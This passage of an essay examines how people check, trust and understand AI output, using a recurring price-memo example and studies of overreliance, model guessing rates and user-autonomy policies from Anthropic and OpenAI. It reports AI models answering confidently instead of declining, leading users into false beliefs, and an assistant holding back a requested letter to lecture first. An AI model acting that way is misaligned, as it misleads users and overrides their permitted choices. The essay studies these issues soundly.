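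The claim stays fixed. In each round, the user picks a small part to check, such as a premise or a calculation, and the model supplies the details. She rejects the claim if the check fails, and gains evidence for it if the check passes. The less likely a false claim was to pass, the stronger the evidence. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she chose in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first. Questions asked only for clarification don't count as evidence.

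If a false claim passes a check at most 40% of the time, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.4, or 2.5. A user who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20. Three passes give only 15.6, so the user needs a fourth, which gives 39.

Requiring a claim to pass more checks screens out more false claims but also rejects more true ones. As a simplified example, suppose a claim must pass five independent checks, each of which passes a false claim 40% of the time and a true claim 95% of the time. A false claim gets through with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and a true claim with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

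| Number of checks | False claims that pass them all | True claims that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 60% |

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 800 are true. A user who runs five checks on each will accept about 619 true claims and only 2 false ones, without understanding the full argument for any of them. She will also reject about 181 true claims. Losing that many true claims to avoid false ones may be worthwhile for a legal filing but not for a list of restaurants.

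The independence assumption matters because several checks can miss the same error. Five checks of the sums in the polished price memo would all pass without revealing the missing elasticity. If every false claim that survives one check also survives the other four, five checks let through 40% of false claims, the same as one. The theorems that Zhang and colleagues prove do not assume independence, but they require each check to keep its chance of exposing a false claim whatever happened in earlier rounds and however cleverly the model answers, which is hard to achieve.

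Choosing checks at random can prevent an assistant from steering the user away from an error. Suppose an assistant claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and checks one at random each round. But if the list is long, each check is unlikely to find a single conflict. With 100 requirements, an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks, all passed, to keep the chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict below 5%. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, misses a single conflict only about 1% of the time.

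Small checks work much better when an error shows up in many places. Suppose a model outputs the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The user can check it by multiplying both the original matrices and the answer by the same random list of zeros and ones, then comparing the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time. For 100-by-100 matrices, the test takes about 30,000 steps, while the full multiplication takes about a million.

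Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication, allowing the same total effort for each method. Under their assumptions, the five tests accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. The full multiplication would be perfect if the person made no mistakes, but its length leaves room for them, so the corresponding bounds are 6.2% and 93.8%. Only the five tests meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But if the full multiplication took half as much effort as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

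Nobody has yet shown that people can carry out such reviews reliably. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model plays the human, without the checks that the theorems require. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of hard science questions, the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, and the rest were right 51.1% of the time. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered. A person could easily have the same problem, which suggests that choosing good checks takes some understanding of the subject.

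### Code that nobody reverted

Companies already rely on tests and reviewers to catch bad code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. If the extra code had been much worse, that share should have risen.

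The measure misses a lot, though. If the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reversals doubles too. Programmers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it, and they can't revert faults they haven't noticed. If they understood the code less well, they might notice fewer faults, which would make the figure look better. Developers told to double their output can also split their work into smaller pull requests. The result is reasonable evidence that the firm avoided an obvious surge in broken code, but it doesn't show whether anyone there could explain the new code to a colleague who needed to change it.

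### Tasks without a check, and models that guess

There is no equivalent of a proof checker for many of the things people ask assistants to do. A program can confirm the sums in the price memo, and the employee can look up where the −0.8 came from, but no program can confirm how customers will behave in June. When a manager asks which of two employees to lay off, even the outcome won't settle whether the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues exclude such contested judgments from their guarantees.

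A track record can sometimes replace a check, but it takes time to build. If the company changes a price every month, it gets twelve forecasts a year to compare with sales. An assistant that is right 60% of the time has about a 23% chance of getting at least nine of the twelve right, while one that is right 80% of the time would average 9.6. By the time the company has enough forecasts to tell the two assistants apart, it may be using a different model.

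Differences between models make this worse. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at different effort settings, which might explain small differences but probably not a range from 4% to 59%.

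These figures are not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions. A model that guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives 918 answers, of which 118, or about 13%, are wrong. A model that guesses wrongly on 4% gives 808 answers, of which 8, or about 1%, are wrong. Someone who learned to trust the more cautious model and then switched to the other would get wrong answers far more often, and might see no difference in the writing.

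Guessing does little harm when a proof checker tests the model's output before it reaches the user, because the checker's kernel rejects invalid proofs. It does the most harm in work like the price memo, where a guessed −0.8 looks the same as one estimated from sales data. Assistants could help by stating which parts of an output have been checked, what the check covered, and which parts are guesses.

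## The case for letting the user decide how much to understand

Some people think that once an assistant has said which parts of an output are guesses, the user should decide how much more to understand. They want the assistant to supply what the user asks for, explain it on request, and not impose lessons. The employee who wants a price memo may know that finance will redo the sums anyway, or she may have a more important report due at noon. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it can't easily judge whether she should spend 40 minutes on elasticity.

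This argument depends on the user knowing more about her situation than the assistant does, which won't always be true. But supporters can also say that a competent adult has the right to use her own time and attention as she likes, even if she uses them badly.

### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith accept forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. They make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, for instance, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

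The test is whether the user would still be content with her choice after thinking it over, not what she wants right now or what would be best for her. Suppose an employee with a meeting in ten minutes wants a finished memo. If she would still be content with that choice on reflection, her reliance is acceptable, even if a lesson would have taught her something.

How she sees the choice in hindsight will depend on what her manager does. If he asks about the 80 lost sales, she will wish she had read an explanation, and if he approves the memo without a question, she will be glad she didn't. It would be odd if his reaction determined whether her choice was acceptable. A more sensible reading is that she should be able to endorse the choice knowing the risks but not the outcome. She can't do that if nobody has told her that the conclusion depends on an elasticity, so even this permissive test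 seems to require the assistant to mention it.

Askell and Carlsmith's advice about bugs also supports leaving the choice to the user. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. They also warn against lectures, needless caveats and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions.

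### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and prefers to put as many as possible at the lowest level, where even the context of a request can override them. It does this partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

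Even so, OpenAI wants models to assume by default that users' long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". In practice, this differs little from Anthropic's example of the person who just wants code, though it sounds like the opposite. OpenAI wants the model to say so briefly if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, but "once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect the user's decision."

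One of OpenAI's examples is more intrusive than that rule. A user fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. Earlier conversations showed that the user is saving for a home, so the model raises this and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a violation. A user who has already thought about the money would probably find this irritating, and the model could have put the same warning above a finished letter.

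OpenAI's rules on clarity and honesty matter more for the price memo. In another example, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. A good answer estimates about 100 and then gives the assumptions behind the estimate, while OpenAI counts the bare number as a violation. It also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. Users can waive that rule only by an explicit instruction, so being in a hurry isn't enough. Under these rules, the memo has to state the elasticity it relies on, but it may be good without teaching the reader about elasticity.

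OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and both concern teenagers. The August update also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no change to the guidance on autonomy or long-term goals.

### Modes for people who want to learn

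OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also built modes for people who do want lessons. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It gives hints, asks guiding questions and checks students' understanding. OpenAI let students turn it off mid-conversation. Google followed in August with Guided Learning in Gemini, which also works through problems step by step but uses more images, videos and quizzes. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other Claude users that August. A version for its programming tool, Claude Code, leaves marked gaps in the code for the user to fill in.

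Opt-in modes fit this view well, because the assistant doesn't have to guess how much the user wants to understand. A student who turns on study mode on Sunday has told the assistant how she wants it to behave, and that is better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection than her plea for the answer on Thursday night. But an employee who thinks she already understands her memo has no reason to look for such a mode, and she is even less likely to turn it on just before a meeting.

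### Three requests for the same memo

Users make most requests without selecting a mode, so the assistant has to rely on what they mention. Suppose three people ask for a memo about raising the price from $10 to $11.

| Who asks | What the request includes | What the assistant can infer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student | An economics course and a deadline tonight | Somebody probably wants the student to learn this | Whether the student wants to |
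| An expert in a hurry | An elasticity of −0.8, a likely range from −0.6 to −1.0, and "no explanations" | She knows what elasticity is | Whether she has compared the range with the break-even point |
| A manager | A presentation to the board on Thursday | Other people will question him | How much he already knows |

For the student, a good default is to offer to work through the problem together, perhaps by asking how a 10% price rise would affect sales if the elasticity is −0.8. Enrolling in a course suggests that the student wants to learn, though less strongly if the course is compulsory. If the student declines the offer, a supporter of user choice would have the assistant write the memo and show the working. A teacher could fairly object that other people rely on the grade.

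A school can settle this in advance by choosing the tool. In an example from OpenAI, a ninth-grader tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep guiding the student, because the developer who set it up has more authority than the user. The user's age also matters. OpenAI's announcement of its principles for teenagers quotes Arthur C. Evans Jr., head of the American Psychological Association, who wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and encourage their "independent thinking and skills".

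The expert should get her memo immediately and without a lesson. But her own range of elasticities extends past the break-even point of about −0.91. At −0.6 the company would sell 940 units and take in $10,340, while at −1.0 it would sell 900 and take in $9,900, which is $100 less than now. The assistant should tell her this in a sentence. Although she asked for no explanations, she would almost certainly want to know that her recommendation might not hold.

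The manager asked only for a memo, but he presumably also wants to get through Thursday's meeting. The assistant can write the memo, state the elasticity in it, and add a few likely questions with short answers on a separate page. One answer could explain that if each unit costs $6 to make, the price rise increases profit as long as the company sells more than 800 units, which it will for any elasticity weaker than −2. This could help him a great deal if the board cares about profit more than revenue, because the case for $11 is then much safer than the memo suggests. If he already knows all this, he can ignore the extra page.

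These inferences can be wrong. The supposed expert may have copied her figures from a colleague's email without understanding them, and the supposed student may be a teacher preparing a model answer. Neither is likely to mind a memo that states its main assumption, which is a reason to state the assumption whoever is asking.

### When people like what they later regret

The hardest problem for this view is that people may make choices they wouldn't endorse later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations, and over 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

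They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

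Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative, sent its words, and regretted sending them. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users showed signs of having acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where the transcript showed that users had actually acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs, but above average where it showed that they had come to believe false things.

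The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team often identified those cases by the users' expressions of regret. The high ratings are more interesting, but they don't prove that users liked the risky part. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might give a thumbs up for sympathy during a breakup and not care much about the advice. Also, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

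In the December conversations, most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. This is also a problem for the reflective test, because a person who never discovers a mistake can sincerely endorse the reliance that led to it. The employee could do the same if her company raises the price, loses revenue, and wrongly blames the weather.

For ordinary work, though, the study is weak evidence against letting users decide. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. They compare some lost skills to navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have GPS. Their lowest risk level covers help with low-stakes or technical tasks, so they probably wouldn't count most price memos as disempowering. A manager who lets an assistant choose which of two employees to lay off is much closer to what they were looking for.

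The study does count against treating approval in the moment as a measure of what users want. Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use it to train the assistant. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had a standard preference model pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. This didn't make such answers much more or less common, so the preference model neither reproduced the apparent taste for them among users who gave ratings nor corrected for it. A supporter of user choice can accept this, since doing what a person asks is different from training a model on whatever earns a thumbs up.

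### The trouble with overruling people

An assistant isn't necessarily justified in overriding what people say they want, because it would have to guess which of them will regret their choice. Such guesses can often be wrong even when the assistant is fairly good at making them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for just a memo would later wish they had got a lesson. If the assistant correctly picks out 80 of them but also picks out 180 of the other 900 (20%), it will impose lessons on 260 people, 69% of whom won't want one even on reflection.

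The result depends heavily on who is asking. On a tutoring site, perhaps half of the 1,000 people would welcome a lesson. The same assistant would then pick out 500 people, 400 of them correctly, which is a good reason for tutoring products to have different defaults.

Overruling people can also be disrespectful, even when the guess is right. The employee has said what she wants, and an assistant that quizzes her anyway treats her as a pupil. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall in the river. But if the danger is uncertain, only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk, so the passer-by should warn him and let him go. An assistant nearly always has time to warn the user, and it rarely knows for certain that the user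 will regret anything.

Mill's argument covers risks that people take for themselves, but work submitted to others often puts those others at risk. Askell and Carlsmith likewise tie autonomy to decisions within a person's "own life and purview". The employee may decide how to spend her own morning, but the company bears the loss if the price is wrong. A lawyer who doesn't want to hear about doubtful citations risks a client's case and a court's time. The risk to others justifies putting the warning where they will see it, but doesn't obviously justify making the user sit through a lesson.

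### One line and an offer

An assistant can avoid most of this conflict by giving people what they asked for, stating the key assumption in one line, and offering to explain more. For the price memo, the line could be "This assumes an elasticity of −0.8, and revenue falls if it is stronger than about −0.91." OpenAI recommends something similar for the possible side effects of a model's advice or actions. When the details are extensive, the model should "summarize the key points up front" and offer to provide the rest.

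Such a line takes very little of users' time. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read and saves 50 of every 1,000 users from a question they couldn't have answered. That is 200 seconds of reading for each person helped. If a ten-minute lesson for everyone helped the same 50, it would take 200 minutes for each person helped. A lesson would probably help more people, and help them more, but it would have to be about 60 times as useful as the line to justify the time.

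The offer is harder to get right. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to use fewer teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…", according to its release notes. Users who see an offer under every answer will probably stop reading the offers, even when one matters. An assistant could make offers only when something important depends on the answer, and stop once the user declines.

Choosing the line also takes judgement. The price memo assumes that competitors won't react, that costs will stay the same and that customers will respond as they have before. A line saying that "market conditions may change" covers all of these but is too vague to help. The line should name an assumption that is uncertain and would reverse the recommendation if wrong, and the assistant has to understand the problem well to find it. The assistant should also put the line in the memo itself, since a note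 in the chat won't reach the manager or the board.

Even after reading a well-chosen line, the user still has to judge whether she needs to know more. The employee may feel that she now understands the memo and turn down the offer without being able to say why the break-even point is −0.91.

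## Whether people notice when they do not understand

An offer to explain helps only if users can tell when they need an explanation. People who want users to decide for themselves expect them to ask when something is unclear. People who favour checked outputs expect users to know which outputs still need a check. Supporters of understanding by default think users will often misjudge both. The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work, gives this view some support, but the original studies tested people on objects such as zippers. Newer experiments give people an AI system and record whether they notice when they should not rely on it.

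### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model got them wrong almost every time.

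In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time people without AI declined 44%, and people with AI declined 3%.

In the other three experiments, half the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

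| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder before every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

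People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

Money helped a little. It led people to ask the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders) and led those with AI to give more correct answers. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that this effect would be smaller when they had AI. None of the three experiments supported this. Where money did make people decline more often, the increase was a few points, with or without AI.

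Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone more than 50% sure. In the first experiment with money, people with AI got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions, roughly the £0.30 they received for taking part. People without AI lost about 8 cents.

These experiments don't measure whether AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. Newer models often got five of the six questions right, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed to identify a car in an Italian comedy. Nobody has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually correct. If they do, declining so rarely would matter much less.

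The figures also make the participants look more foolish than they were. Someone who doesn't remember a uniform gains some evidence from a chatbot's definite answer, and nothing on the screen showed that this model was bad at films. With a better model, being 76% confident would be reasonable. The researchers also counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. By that measure, an employee who wrote "probably −0.8, but I haven't checked" would not have suspended judgement, even though her manager would know to be careful.

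Still, people with AI had learned little about the films beyond what the chatbot told them, and they almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. If asked how they knew, most could only have pointed to the chatbot.

### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people can work out by thinking, unlike the colour of a uniform. The problems came from a test in which each one has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20.

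The three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people, who each answered seven problems. An assistant based on GPT-4o was available for most of the problems. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some errors, but not many. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. Counting the problems on which they didn't consult it, people with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong.

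Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The evidence does not fully support that name. They recorded which answers people gave, which does not distinguish people who read the justification carefully and found it convincing from people who copied the answer. The assistant's errors were also the ones people tend to make anyway, since more than half the answers people gave without it were wrong.

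By a rough estimate from the same figures, an assistant would raise people's average score if it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way however reliable it was. This assistant was wrong about half the time, and people still scored slightly higher with it on average, at about 51% compared with about 45% without it. But confidence rose more than accuracy. People without the assistant rated their confidence at 65%, about 20 points above their actual score, and people with it rated theirs at 77%, about 26 points above.

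In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw and 67.4% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong answers and 80.3% of the correct ones.

In the third experiment, people earned $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the correct advice. Their trust was better calibrated than the control group's, although they still accepted most of the wrong advice. Because people got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Money alone did little to make people decline the film questions, so the feedback may have mattered more, but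 these problems are also much easier to check than the film questions.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so. In the second experiment, about a third of participants consulted the assistant at most once. This protected them from its errors but also meant they missed its help, and they were about as accurate as people working alone.

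### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. About a quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources, such as search results. Some of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI products, and the others at the Ad Council Research Institute.

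Some people checked because they would have to answer for the work. One wrote "Always as I am responsible for the results", and others mentioned clients or the embarrassment of being wrong. When people didn't check, they often said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would use up the time it saved. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI.

About 11% said they checked an answer when it looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach could fail when the only errors are hard to spot. It would fail for the polished price memo, because nothing in it looks odd to someone who has never heard of elasticity.

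Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Some also said that lack of time kept them from thinking critically. The link between confidence and critical thinking is a correlation, and part of it may be harmless, since people may trust AI most on the tasks it does well. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) points out that the survey also relies on how people perceive their own thinking, with no objective measure of performance. People can't report skipping a check if they don't notice that they skipped it.

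Records of behaviour avoid that problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. The people who relied on the model least made sure they understood the task and went through the material in detail. Those who relied on it heavily often copied whole paragraphs and skipped checking that they understood the task. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it, so noticing that something might be wrong doesn't always lead people to reject it.

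### Making people decide first, or wait

Designers have tried using *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a task so that the user has to think before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential test before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

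| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall performance. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, which should have raised their overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, so they may have lost some of the benefit by rejecting good advice, although differences this small could be chance. The three designs did about equally well, so there is no strong reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

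Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If each 30-second wait made people 16 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, delaying 100 answers would add 50 minutes. With an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, this would prevent four errors, or one for about every 12 minutes of waiting. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, preventing one error would take more than two and a half hours of waiting. Delaying every answer therefore makes little sense for an accurate assistant, but a delay might be worthwhile for a legal filing that somebody is about to submit.

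People rated the forcing functions as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were only slightly less willing to use them often, and that difference could be due to chance. The forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were also better at resisting wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so forcing functions may help least the people who are most likely to accept a wrong answer.

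### Asking questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is a rough test of Sarkar's proposal for an assistant that challenges its user. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about what the plan's steps assumed, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

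People who got the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the only statistically reliable difference was from the what-if group, which accepted the most, and the effect was small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions.

A second analysis, which adjusts for the tasks and people's traits, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, people who got the questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who got no questions. But this analysis also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the analysis would suggest that the questions about assumptions helped. As it stands, the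 study gives little reason to think that either kind of question works better than asking nothing.

The what-if result is a little surprising, because being able to answer such questions is a good sign of understanding. But when an assistant asks an employee what would happen if the elasticity were −1.2, she may not know, give a vague answer and move on. In interviews with 12 other people, several said that the questions made them think harder. One called the what-if questions "more mental work than I expected". In the main experiment, people rated the combination of both kinds as the most helpful, although it didn't reliably improve their judgements.

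Some earlier work is more discouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that a few studies found forcing functions can make overreliance worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who see too many warnings. An assistant that asks a question about every memo could easily have the same effect.

### Showing people where to look

A less intrusive remedy is to mark the parts of an answer that deserve attention. A collection of design examples from Microsoft includes two ways to do this for code. One highlights words or symbols to which the model assigned a low probability when it generated them. The other highlights those that a programmer will probably need to edit.

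These two methods can give very different results. A model may give "so" and "therefore" each a low probability although either would be fine, and give a very high probability to a wrong number that appears often in its training data. In the price memo, the first method, which marks low-probability words, could highlight a harmless adjective and leave the −0.8 unmarked. The second is closer to what the employee needs, but it depends on predicting well which parts people would change, and she would still have to know what to do about a highlighted number.

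Assistants can also express doubt in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but…". Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple form of this by showing one group the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. This group did not do reliably better than people who saw only the advice and its explanation. General warnings may be even less useful. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people liked the instruction "Verify the results" much more than the statement that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew. Several wanted to know how to verify them.

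Microsoft also describes an AI that asks questions about a specific step in an argument. In its example, somebody argues that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity because Britain repealed an equality bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill shows that all government action would fail. For the price memo, it might ask, "Customers barely reacted to the last price rise, but does it follow that they won't react now that a competitor charges $10?" This is much more specific than asking the employee to think critically, and it could show her a gap in the argument she hadn't seen.

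However, the assistant has to find the weak step first. If it doesn't recognise that −0.8 is a guess, it will probably ask about something else. If it does, it can say so, which takes the employee less time than answering a question. A question is more useful when she needs to practise the reasoning, perhaps because the board will ask her something similar.

Assistants could also say "I don't know." The film experiments depended on a model that answered questions it should have declined, and current models differ widely in how often they do this. Declining wouldn't help when a model is confidently wrong, but it would remove many bad answers without relying on users to notice them.

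### Missing an error and missing a gap

Most of these experiments tested whether people notice that an answer is wrong, and none tested whether people notice that they don't understand a correct one. By their measures, an employee who forwards a correct memo without reading it has done well. The film questions come closest, because people who decline to answer have to recognise that they don't know. But those questions are about simple facts, such as the colour of a uniform, that a person can know without having to understand much.

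The errors were also far more common than most users of a good assistant would expect. The advice was almost always wrong in the film experiments, wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and wrong a quarter of the time in the meal experiment. Rarer errors do less harm overall, but people get less practice at spotting them and have less reason to look. It is hard to say whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

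Participants also risked only small sums, and nobody would question them about their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable for accuracy. An employee who has to defend her work to her manager might therefore be more careful than someone answering film questions for £0.30. But the Delaware lawyer didn't check his citations, even though he had signed the brief and could expect his opponents to read it closely.

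The employee probably can't judge whether she is ready for the meeting by how confident she feels, since access to AI can raise confidence without raising accuracy to match. A better test, like the one in the zipper studies, would be to close the memo and try to explain what would happen to revenue at $12.

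## Whether people can explain or redo work after AI help

Researchers have put thousands of people in roughly the position of the employee who closes her memo. They let people use an AI for a while, take it away, and then ask them to solve a similar problem, take a quiz or explain the work they just handed in. The results depend a good deal on whether the AI supplied finished answers or helped people find their own. Most of these experiments test whether people can do a new task alone, which is related to but different from defending work they have already done.

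### A quarter of an hour with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In two trials, people solved fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. About half the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, GPT-5 already had the solution to each problem, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three final problems. Each session took about 15 minutes.

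| Trial | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI taken away | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

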